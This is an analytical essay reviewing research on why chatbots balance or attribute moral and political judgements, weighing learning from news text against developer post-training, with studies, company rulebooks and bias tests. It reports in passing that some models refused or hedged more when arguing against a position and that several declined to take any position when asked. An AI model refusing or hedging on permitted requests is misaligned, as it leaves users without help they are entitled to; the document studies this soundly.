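Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether models argue equally well for either side when asked, using a procedure based on Anthropic's tests of its own models. A judge model rated 14.5 percent of the paired responses uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. Two other judges gave different totals, one of them below 3 percent, but agreed on the topics and the direction of the imbalance. In uneven pairs, models gave more help to the side in favour 11.5 times as often as to the side against. They also hedged more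 when arguing against something than when arguing for it, and refused nearly three times as often.

Balance applied in this way can favour one side. A reporter who added "but supporters disagree" to every criticism of immigration and never added "but critics disagree" to praise of it would be favouring immigration, even though noting disagreement is a device of neutral reporting.

### How general the habit is

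Models balance views on questions that resemble those in Hallin's sphere of legitimate controversy and take a position on questions that resemble those in his sphere of consensus. They condemned racism and affirmed freedom from slavery much as a newspaper would, and they wrote about the ethics of abortion as an open dispute. But the line between the two spheres falls in a different place for models than for an American newsroom. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested advocated gender-inclusive language, and GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care in Schaul's test. A news reporter would treat both as open questions.

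Some of Google's models balance opposing views more than their competitors do in several unrelated tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides of political questions most often, Gemini 2.5 Pro most often mentioned opposing views on human rights, and Gemini 3 Pro most often avoided answering yes or no. The versions and measures differ, but the similar results are unlikely to be a coincidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception, as it hedged on human rights about as rarely as Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 3 Pro can also take sides when asked. In Adas and colleagues' study, it complied more often than any other model when users told it to support or challenge a belief.

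None of this shows how often models report moral judgements as journalists do, because the scoring methods don't separate judgements that a model asserts from those it attributes to others. If a model answers the question about Millbrook with "Charities have called the closure cruel, and doctors have called it reckless," it has taken no moral position, but Schaul's method would presumably count the answer as one-sided, and Röttger and colleagues' classifier would presumably label it "only con". Both methods would probably record some balance in the answer "The closure is cruel, even though it saves money," which does take a clear moral position.

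## The case that models learn the habit from news text

Reporters write "critics called the policy cruel", and chatbots sometimes answer moral questions in the same way. A natural guess is that the chatbots picked this up from the reporters. This absorption hypothesis combines three claims:

1. In news reports, words of moral judgement such as "cruel" mostly appear inside quotations or next to a phrase such as "critics said".
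2. A model that learns to predict news also learns this pattern, and learns which subjects and kinds of document go with it.
3. A question about a public controversy calls the pattern up, because much of what people write about public controversies is news.

The hypothesis could be true even if news is a small part of the corpus, because a model predicts from the text in front of it. Suppose that reporters attribute 90 percent of the moral judgements they print, columnists 30 percent and people on forums 10 percent (all invented figures). After a dateline and the words "The closure of the town's night shelter", a model can be almost certain that it is in a news report, so it will attribute about 90 percent of the judgements that follow. Without the dateline, it has to allow for other kinds of text. If half of what people write about shelter closures is news, a fifth is columns and the rest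 is forum posts, the model should attribute

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.54

of its moral judgements on the subject. News might be only 4 percent of the whole corpus, and this share would be the same.

If the hypothesis is right, a base model should already balance and attribute views before any post-training. The habit should weaken if news is removed from the training corpus and strengthen if more is added. It should be stronger on questions that newspapers treat as open than on those they treat as settled. It should also be weaker in languages such as French, because French reporters have traditionally seen less need to separate fact from comment. A model that learned the habit from reporters might write "charities have called the closure cruel", but it would have had little chance to learn "only you can decide", which reporters seldom write about a council vote.

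### How much of the news reporters attribute

Linguists have counted attributions most thoroughly in *The Wall Street Journal*. The Penn Discourse TreeBank is a collection of the newspaper's articles in which annotators marked how statements relate to one another, for instance as cause and effect. In *Attribution and its annotation in the Penn Discourse TreeBank*, Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues (2006) also recorded who made the statements. In their preliminary annotations, 34 percent of the relations had someone other than the writer as the source of the relation itself or of a statement in it. They write that crediting everything to the writer would be wrong two-thirds of the time, but their figure implies about one-third.

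*PARC 3.0* (Pareti, 2016) records 19,712 attributions in the same collection and marks the source of each, the content, and the cue that connects them, such as "said". Of these attributions, 14 percent are direct quotations, another 14 percent put part of the content in quotation marks, and 72 percent use no quotation marks, as in "the minister said the closure was necessary". Writers mentioned the source in 92 percent of cases and otherwise left it out, often using a word such as "reportedly". They used 527 different verbs as cues, 40 percent of them only once. A model that learns to attribute views as these writers do must therefore learn something more general than a few stock phrases.

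Political reporters seem at first to attribute twice as often. Newell, Margolin and Ruths (2018), in *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, annotated articles that seven American outlets published about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in the year before the 2016 election. They found one attribution for every 32 words, compared with one for every 69 in Pareti's corpus. But when their annotators went over 56 of Pareti's articles again, they estimated that hers had caught only about 42 percent of the attributions. Correcting for this gives

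69 × 0.42 ≈ 29

words per attribution, so the *Journal*'s writers attributed about as often as the campaign reporters did. Two independent sets of articles, published more than 25 years apart, therefore agree that a reader of American news meets an attribution every sentence or two.

Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles*, labelled 1,304 articles by hand and found that about 47 percent of sentences contained information from an identifiable source. They then used a program trained on those labels to estimate the share in another 9,051 articles, which came to 57 percent. The first sentence of an article was the most likely to depend on a source, and the second was the least likely.

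All of these counts include much that has nothing to do with right and wrong. Newell and colleagues counted "Sally plans to run for president" as an attribution because it describes somebody's intention. Spangher and colleagues counted share prices, court records and things the reporter had seen. Their unsourced sentences also include the journalist's own analysis, where any moral judgements by the reporter would appear. None of the four annotation projects marked which words were moral judgements, so they show that reporters attribute a lot, but not whether reporters attribute moral words such as "cruel" more often than descriptive words such as "crowded".

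The evidence about moral words comes mostly from close reading. *Media power and the rhetorical potential of the “hard news” report* (2009) analyses a British newspaper story about a man who won about £200,000 for stress he suffered as warden of a council's Gypsy site. The reporter never explicitly judges anyone's behaviour and leaves all such judgements to outside sources. Linguists call this style "reporter voice". *Appraisal and Authorial Voice*, which uses the same kind of analysis, distinguishes several journalistic voices by their evaluative language, including judgements of behaviour. Close reading can show that the style exists, but not how much of a news archive is written in it.

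Harvard students counted how often *The New York Times* called waterboarding torture. They found that in the 2000s the newspaper almost never did so in its own voice but often quoted people who did. This is the pattern the hypothesis requires. But the count covers one loaded word, which the students chose because of a famous dispute over it, and the newspaper used the word much more readily about other countries. A model trained on those articles could have learned both habits and which countries each applied to.

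A wider count would not be hard to make. Pareti built a program that finds attributions in raw text. It identified 65 percent of them with exactly the right boundaries, and 78 percent of those it marked were correct. A researcher could run such a program over a news archive and count how often words like "cruel", "unjust" and "shameful" fall inside attributed passages. That rate would have to be compared with the rate for all words, because if half of all words in the news are attributed, half of the moral words would be too, even if reporters treated them like any others. For the hypothesis to hold, moral words in the news must be attributed much more often than words in general, and more often than moral words in opinion columns.

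### Whose values the text contains

When a reporter attributes a judgement to a source, readers learn what the source thinks but not what the reporter thinks. A reporter leaves a judgement unattributed only where she expects no reader to object, in what Hallin called the sphere of consensus, so unattributed judgements show which values she assumes her readers share. A model trained on news should therefore learn those shared values as well as reticence, and because the values appear in its training text only as plain fact, it should learn them in that form.

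Reporters can also convey values through what they choose to attribute. *Exploring the axiological workings of 'reporter voice' news stories* (2012) examines how news stories written in an impersonal style can still favour a value position. A report on the Millbrook shelter might quote two volunteers and a doctor at length before giving the minister one line. Every judgement in it would have a source, but readers would still probably conclude that the minister was in the wrong.

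Critics of the press often assume that the values in news text are those of individual journalists. In a 2013 survey, 28 percent of American journalists identified as Democrats and 7 percent as Republicans. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx, 2026) tested the assumption by following journalists who changed jobs. Reporters should keep their slant after the move if it is their own, and write like their new colleagues if it comes from the outlet.

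The researchers measured slant with a small language model, which they trained on about 180,000 articles that politicians had shared on Twitter. The model predicted from an article's text whether a Democrat or a Republican had shared it, and was right 82 percent of the time, averaged over the two parties. The researchers then used it to score about nine million articles from 279 American newspapers between 2013 and 2018. For the main comparison, they used journalists who had written at least five articles in a row at one paper and then at least five at another.

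When journalists changed newspapers, their slant moved on average 77 percent of the way from the old paper's average to the new one's. Suppose the *Millbrook Gazette* averages 0.40 on a scale from 0 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican), and a rival averages 0.50. A *Gazette* reporter who joined the rival would write articles about 0.077 further to the right. The change appeared in the first article and did not grow afterwards, so journalists did not seem to be adapting gradually to the new paper's slant. The change was not simply due to covering different subjects, because the typical slant of their topics hardly changed.

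The other 23 percent stayed with the journalist, but it may not reflect ideology. Boxell and colleagues point out that reporters also take their contacts, expertise and writing style with them. They add that their imperfect measure of what each outlet wants could make the outlet's influence look smaller than it is. The slant score covers the opening of each article, including quotations, so it can't distinguish a conservative reporter from one with conservative sources.

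When Boxell and colleagues modelled how journalists and papers choose each other, they found that journalists accounted for 10 percent of the variation in slant between articles. Using a separate method, they found that journalists accounted for 14 percent of the differences in average slant between outlets. Simpler calculations for individual articles gave 8 percent for journalists and 20 percent for outlets among journalists who moved between outlets, and 16 and 19 percent in the full sample. In all of these estimates, journalists accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Boxell and colleagues also estimated that if a third of journalists were Democrats, a third Republicans and a third neither, the average article would move right by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too little for a reader to notice.

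So what a model learns from news should depend more on which outlets are in its corpus than on the party membership of their reporters. But the study measures party slant, not how often a newspaper attributes its moral judgements.

### Whether news in pretraining changes a model's answers

Feng, Park and colleagues did an early experiment on this question in 2023. They continued the pretraining of two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news articles or Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted towards the politics of the new text, though mostly not by much. Neither model was a chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether such a shift would survive post-training.

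Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted;
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, date and length;
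- random web pages from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text in many languages.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents and gave each copy the same post-training on English example answers. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and chose whichever was more favourable to the Chinese government.

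After the model was retrained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o chose its answer as the more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. If the retraining had no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent, and with 144 questions the margin of error is six or seven points. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Because the other state news covered similar events in the same years, the extra effect of the scripted articles must come from how they were written or what they claimed about those events.

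This is good evidence for part of the absorption hypothesis. Training on a few thousand news articles changed what a model said about politics, and the change remained after post-training in another language. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, smaller in Japanese and smaller again in Korean, in line with how much of their writing those languages share with Chinese. One would expect this if models draw on the training text that most resembles the question.

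The experiment probably produced a larger effect than ordinary training would. The Chinese articles came at the very end of the model's pretraining, and models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from earlier. The post-training was also lighter than what companies do, and was not designed to change political answers.

Waight and colleagues found signs of the same effect in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent on other questions. Across 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers in its language tended to be compared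 with those in English. These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from that of everything else written in a language, so they are weaker evidence than the Llama experiment.

### A change of view without a change of manner

None of this shows that a model can learn from news to report views rather than take a side. GPT-4o scored how favourable each answer was to the Chinese government, and an answer could become more favourable without becoming more or less balanced. The correlations Ceron and colleagues found between models and their corpora also concern which side a model takes.

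The answers that Waight and colleagues print are all assertive. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, as did the model trained on random web pages. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, and the one trained on other state news answered that it is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system. None of these answers took the form "critics call China an autocracy, while the government describes it as a people's democracy".

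This result doesn't support the hypothesis, though a defender could fairly say that it is to be expected. Articles scripted by the government presumably don't give its critics equal space, so training on them wouldn't teach a model to start balancing. But the original model already answered flatly, so its flat answers after training may not have come from the articles.

The same design would work for the question about manner, with different text. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a base model on American news reports and another on opinion columns about the same events. They would then give both copies the same post-training, ask them whether it is cruel to close a night shelter in February, and count the moral judgements in each model's answers, separating those stated outright from those attributed to someone else. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on reports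 should produce more attributed judgements, even if both models lean equally far to the left.

The test can also be run on a base model, which takes less compute than using a chatbot. A researcher can give the model the opening of a text about the Millbrook shelter and compare the probabilities of two continuations, "The policy is cruel" and "Critics called the policy cruel". Wettig and colleagues have already trained 512 tiny models on mixtures with different amounts of news. Models that small could hardly discuss the ethics of housing, but they can assign probabilities to sentences. If the hypothesis is right, those trained on more news should give the attributed version a higher relative probability.

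The open model FlexOlmo could be used to test the effect of removing news text. It has separate modules trained on different kinds of text, including one trained on news articles that its developers extracted from a web corpus with a classifier. Users can run the model with or without this module. If balanced answers became rarer without it, that would considerably strengthen the hypothesis. No change would weaken the hypothesis somewhat, though the rest of the model might have learned the habit from news articles that the classifier missed.

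### Whether a little news is enough

Most of a model's training text is not news, especially after quality filtering. The hypothesis can still be true if news makes up a much larger share of the training text about public controversies.

The Chinese data suggest how large the difference can be. Waight and colleagues looked for passages in CulturaX that closely matched the wording of state-coordinated news. They found such matches in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, or about 3.1 million. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was much higher. According to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, it peaked at 24 percent for documents about the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. That is about 15 times the overall share:

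24 / 1.64 ≈ 15.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording reached the corpus through other pages, which a count of news sites would have missed. Something similar must happen in English when blogs and forums copy paragraphs from the news. The effect is probably smaller, because the Chinese government scripts articles for many papers to print, while American papers covering the same housing dispute mostly write their own.

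The more serious difficulty is that much of the other text on public controversies does take positions. After the DCLM filter, news reports made up 3.9 percent of Wettig's corpus, while nonfiction writing, comment sections and personal blogs together made up 49.4 percent, or nearly 13 times as much text. Even if a news report were ten times as likely as the others to concern a public controversy, they would still supply more text about such controversies than the news does:

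10 × 3.9 = 39 < 49.4.

Much of that text is about recipes, holidays and software, and some bloggers write as carefully as any reporter. But people who comment on a shelter closure rarely attribute their own outrage to critics, so most of the moral judgements in a model's training data are probably in the writer's own voice. A model that simply copied the most common style in its corpus would take positions more readily than a newspaper does.

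### Whether a question calls up the news

The hypothesis depends on a question steering the model towards news reports and away from columns, blogs and comments. This is its weakest point, because a question to a chatbot doesn't look like the start of a news story. "Is it cruel to close the shelter in February?" has no dateline and doesn't mention an official or the day something happened. It looks like the kind of forum post that gets opinionated replies.

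The invented figures from earlier show how much this matters. Reporters still attribute 90 percent of their moral judgements, columnists 30 percent and forum users 10 percent. But suppose that the question makes the model expect a forum reply with a probability of 80 percent, a column with 15 percent and a news report with only 5 percent. The model would now attribute

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.17

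of its moral judgements, down from 54 percent. Its training text is the same as before, and so is everything it learned about reporters. Only the prompt is different.

One could answer that this describes a base model, while people talk to chat models. Post-training teaches a model to reply in the voice of a well-informed, impersonal assistant, whatever the question looks like. That voice is closer to a news report than to an angry comment, so a model that adopts it might also adopt the reporter's habit of attribution, even if no developer asked for that. This is the most plausible version of the hypothesis, because it explains how a habit learned from a small part of the corpus could show up in answers to ordinary questions. But it no longer predicts that base models would show the habit when asked the same questions, and it makes the developers' choice of voice part of the cause.

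Comparisons of writing style give this version of the case only limited support. In a 2025 study, the statistician Alex Reinhart and colleagues compared human and model-written texts using grammatical features that linguists use to tell registers apart. Chat models differed from the human writers more than base models did, so the register that post-training produces isn't simply a human one the model already knew. But grammar is only indirect evidence, since a model can learn reporters' habit of attributing judgements without learning their sentence structure.

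Models' answers only partly fit the hypothesis. Models distinguish open questions from settled ones much as newspapers do, but they also take sides on some questions that a news reporter would leave to the people she quotes. When a model declines to judge because the answer "depends on your values", that phrase is much more likely to come from advice columns or counselling leaflets than from news reports.

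A model that attributes moral judgements exactly as a reporter does might have learned the habit from encyclopedias rather than from news. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to attribute opinions to the people who hold them instead of stating them as facts. Encyclopedia-style articles make up more of both of Wettig's filtered corpora than news reports do. They also resemble a chatbot's answers more closely, since they explain a subject to someone who has just looked it up. To find out which source a model imitates, researchers would have to train one copy without the news reports and another without the encyclopedia-style articles.

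## The case that developers train the habit in afterwards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published rules on how a chatbot should handle controversial questions, and developers use post-training to make models follow such rules. A model may therefore balance opposing views because its developer trained it to, and might do so even if its training data had contained no news articles.

If developers train models to balance views after pretraining, base models should seldom do it, and the chat models made from them should do it more often. Companies with different policies should also produce different models, even if they trained them on much the same web pages.

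### What the developers asked for

In February 2023, OpenAI published part of its instructions to the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. On a controversial topic, the model should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements. It should not side with a party or judge one group good and another bad. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the model should write one without qualifications. It should not argue in its own voice for atrocities such as slavery or genocide, though it could describe the arguments of people who had. The instructions dated from July 2022, so OpenAI wanted the model to attribute opinions to the people who held them before it released ChatGPT that November.

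In May 2024 OpenAI published a fuller rulebook, the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the rulebook's default behaviours. According to *Large Language Model Specifications*, a copy of OpenAI's draft, the company intended researchers and data annotators to follow the rules when they created training data, and based parts of them on instructions it already used.

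OpenAI's passage on objectivity closely resembles Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Wikipedia asks editors to represent fairly and proportionately the significant views that reliable sources have published. OpenAI asked for fair descriptions of significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources, with "due weight" for each and opinions attributed to the people who hold them. The BBC also uses the phrase "due weight", but the combination is Wikipedia's, and OpenAI almost certainly had that policy in mind.

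Under the February 2025 version, the model should by default respond to moral questions by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. This fits Javed and colleagues' finding that no model hedged on slavery or torture. A model that had learned from newspapers what everybody agrees on wouldn't have hedged either, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

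In an example from the version that OpenAI (2025) published that October, a father of two daughters who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his view. The approved answer tells him that "supporters of candidate Y argue that Candidate X is unqualified", attributing the criticism as a reporter would. A rejected answer begins "Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy", stating an opinion outright as a columnist might. OpenAI preferred the first for a reason that has little to do with journalism. It didn't want the model to tailor political persuasion to an individual, because a campaigner could pose as the voter he hoped to manipulate.

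In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops most of the guidance on style but keeps objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not give them one merely because it thinks they would like it. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". He quotes a new passage warning that a model which privately decides what people really want, or what society should choose, would replace their judgement with its own. Schudson's journalists gave much the same reason for not acting as moral guides.

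Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Under the passage on even-handedness in the January 2026 version, Claude should by default keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should use neutral words rather than loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which is roughly where journalists in Hallin's account start quoting both sides. The constitution also treats a deliberately vague answer given only to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty.

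Anthropic has also explained that it trains for this by writing down traits it wants Claude to have, then using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. One trait, which the company published in November 2025, is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This is the most direct evidence that developers train the habit in afterwards, because Anthropic describes the training as well as the aim.

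Google wrote in its overview of the Gemini app that Gemini should offer multiple perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a specific one.

These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted but weaker evidence of how their models behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Google and OpenAI both say they want balance, but Gemini gave both sides on most of Schaul's questions, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave one. Something besides the written policy must therefore affect the result, perhaps how much weight each company gives the policy in training.

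### How the companies grade their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a "liberal charged" one to a "conservative charged" one. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and the conservative charged version begins by declaring that the country is being invaded. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for

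- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI says a model expresses a personal opinion when it frames political views as its own "rather than attributing to sources". An answer that called the Millbrook policy cruel would presumably lose marks, but one that said "Critics called the policy cruel" would not. OpenAI built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them, so grading that favors attribution could make it a habit in the model.

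The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Biased answers most often gave an opinion as the model's own, covered one side or amplified the user's language. Refusals were rare. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The scores are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. The grader was also an OpenAI model applying OpenAI's definition of bias.

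OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so this says little about political answers. If one response in a thousand were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to

0.0001 / 0.001 = 10 percent

of them.

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of help but took opposite political sides. A pair about Millbrook might ask for one essay in favour of closing the shelter and another in favour of keeping it open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66.

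A model can get a perfect score on this measure by writing two equally one-sided essays. Anthropic separately counted how often models acknowledged opposing views, and the figures were much lower: 46 percent for Opus 4.1, 34 for Grok 4, 31 for Llama 4 and 28 for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally even-handed, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views far more often. Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer Claude models, and Amayuelas and colleagues used a version of it in their study of 16 languages.

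The companies therefore reward different things under similar names. A model trained to do well on OpenAI's test would learn to attribute opinions and cover several sides in one answer, while one trained only for even-handedness between paired prompts would learn to help each user equally well.

### The executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about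 them.

The order requires less balance than its reputation suggests. Its two principles do not require a model to give both sides of every dispute, and a company can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications and evaluations. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and a newspaper that described the subject that way in a news story would be taking a side.

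Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to write the principles into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documentation, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. Agencies must also have a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

The order gives developers a commercial reason to prove that their models are neutral, since the federal government is a large customer. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggests that it may not be a coincidence that OpenAI's evaluation came less than three months after the order. That may be right about the evaluation, but OpenAI had been telling reviewers not to take sides since 2022. In January 2025, the company had even removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, saying it wanted to streamline the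 document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). The order came too late to have started the habit, though it may have strengthened it in later models.

### Neutral answers before and after post-training

The policies would explain the habit only if models change in the right way during post-training. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Side Are You On?*, a study of how models respond to politicians. They collected posts on X by about 200 politicians from governing and opposition parties in 23 countries, translated them into English, and used a model to remove uncontroversial ones. They then grouped similar posts and took one from each group. The resulting collection, WorldPOLL, has 4,600 posts, with 100 for each side in each country.

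For each post, a model identified the main position and then chose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". It did this five times, with questions such as whether it agreed with the position, supported it or viewed it favourably. The table gives the share of neutral answers from three model families.

| Family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
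| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Neutral answers became more common in all three model families, which come from different companies. Osman and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect developers' efforts to make models more politically neutral. All three families came out before the executive order, so the order can't be the cause.

This is the best available evidence that post-training makes models more reluctant to take sides, and it goes against the simplest version of the absorption hypothesis, which predicts that base models already have the habit. But the chat models still gave an answer other than "neutral" between 78 and 89 percent of the time. They were also inconsistent about when to be neutral. The Gemma chat model's five answers to a post agreed less often than the base model's (49.5 percent against 60.8), but when Osman and colleagues left out "neutral" and "not sure", the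 rates were almost equal (68.2 and 67.8 percent). Much of the inconsistency was therefore about whether to take a side at all. If the model had a firm rule about which subjects call for neutrality, rephrasing the question would not change its answers this much.

Unlike writing a balanced answer, choosing "neutral" from a list doesn't involve describing anyone's view, so these figures also can't show whether post-training teaches models to attribute views to the people who hold them.

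### Stronger positions after post-training

Two other comparisons seem to point the opposite way. In both of them, chat models took clearer positions than base models did.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave models policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of a large survey of American voters. They mostly used chat models, but they also questioned the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They put the questions to each version ten times, five with "Support" listed before "Oppose" and five with the order reversed. They then used each version's most common answer to each question to place that version on the same political scale as the voters, with negative scores on the Democratic side.

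Most of the base models scored within about a point of voters who favoured neither party. The exception was Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions. The chat versions were all further left, scoring around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, compared with −3.06 for the average strong Democrat. Qwen shifted most, by 3.4 points, and Llama least, by 1.0. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the models' partisan lean.

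They also measured how consistent the answers were by counting each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then taking the variance. If *p* is the share of conservative answers,

variance = 4*p*(1 − *p*).

An even mix of answers scores 1, and answers all on one side score 0. The median voter scored about 0.79 (a 73 to 27 split), and strong partisans averaged 0.61 (about 81 to 19). The base models were at least as mixed as the median voter, while the chat models were as one-sided as strong partisans.

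Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of base and chat models on 79 scenarios about disputes between countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down. The models had to say which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, so a model couldn't seem to favour China merely because it tended to pick the country named first. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions, as a model with a real preference should.

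They measured preferences in log-odds, where 0 means that the model favours neither country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 on China as a base model to +2.91 as a chat model. They describe this as an 18-fold shift in the odds, but 18 to 1 is where the chat model ended up. The change itself was slightly larger:

e^(2.91 + 0.15) ≈ 21.

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its maker's country. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. This pattern might be chance, since seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese chat model that ended up clearly favouring China. When it explained its reasoning for a sentence or two before choosing, its choices were almost evenly divided, although it still put somewhat higher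 probability on China when it chose.

### How a model can become more partisan and more neutral

These results are compatible because they measure different things: which side a model takes, how reliably it takes that side, and whether it asserts a position, attributes it to others or declines to take one. Post-training can change all three, though not necessarily as the developer intended.

Suppose a base model answers ten questions about housing policy and takes the left's side on six and the right's on four. After post-training, it takes the left's side on eight and answers "neutral" to the other two. A researcher could correctly report that neutral answers rose from none to 20 percent, or that the model moved left and now takes the left's side whenever it takes a side.

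The tests also differed in the answers they allowed. Osman and colleagues let models answer "neutral", while Aldahoul and colleagues asked them to answer as a voter and either support or oppose a policy. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked the chat models to answer "as an LLM" instead, several refused to take a position. This reticence seems to come partly from the role of an AI assistant, which models learn mainly in post-training. To make chat models less likely to refuse, Bladon and Bent began each question by acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives and asking the model to choose anyway. They found that this preface made little difference to the preferences they measured, but their method was bound to hide some of the models' reluctance to choose.

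Bladon and Bent also told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible. Averaged over the two kinds of question, a little over half of its preference for China remained. Asking a model to be neutral therefore doesn't necessarily remove its underlying preference.

Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already shared its corpus's pattern of political views. This is compatible with base models being near the centre, because a correlation ignores how strong the views are. Training data may therefore give a model a faint lean that post-training amplifies.

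This would fit the Llama base model, which was already left of centre on the 2022 questions before post-training moved it further left. It fits Qwen's lean on China less well, because the base model leaned very slightly the other way. Nobody has yet run the same political test on OLMo 3, Llama and Qwen before and after post-training, so it is still unknown how often post-training amplifies a lean and how often it creates one.

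### Why base models are hard to question

The comparisons also depend on taking a base model's answers at face value, which is risky. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, researchers give them a form to fill in and measure the probability of each permitted answer. Sometimes a model gives almost no probability to any of them. Mistral's base model gave a total of 0.0004 to the two letters that Bladon and Bent offered, so any preference between the letters is based on a tiny share of the model's probability.

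Even when a base model picks an option, it may be responding to the question's format rather than its content. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped Mistral Nemo because its base version always chose whichever answer came first. The other three base models mostly gave the same answer in both orders, which rules out that problem but not a tendency to agree. A model that said "Support" to everything would pass the same check. Because the survey contains both liberal and conservative proposals, that model would also seem to hold a mixture of views and would probably land near the centre. Llama gave no neutral answers in WorldPOLL, but this might likewise result from how the base model handled the list of options and not mean that it had an opinion on every post.

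The way chat models begin their answers can mislead researchers. Zhipu's GLM 4 began its answers with a line break, so it first appeared to put almost no probability on either answer letter, as if it were refusing. When Bladon and Bent supplied the line break themselves, it answered normally. A similar correction for Yi 1.5, another Chinese model, reversed the apparent direction of the change from base to chat.

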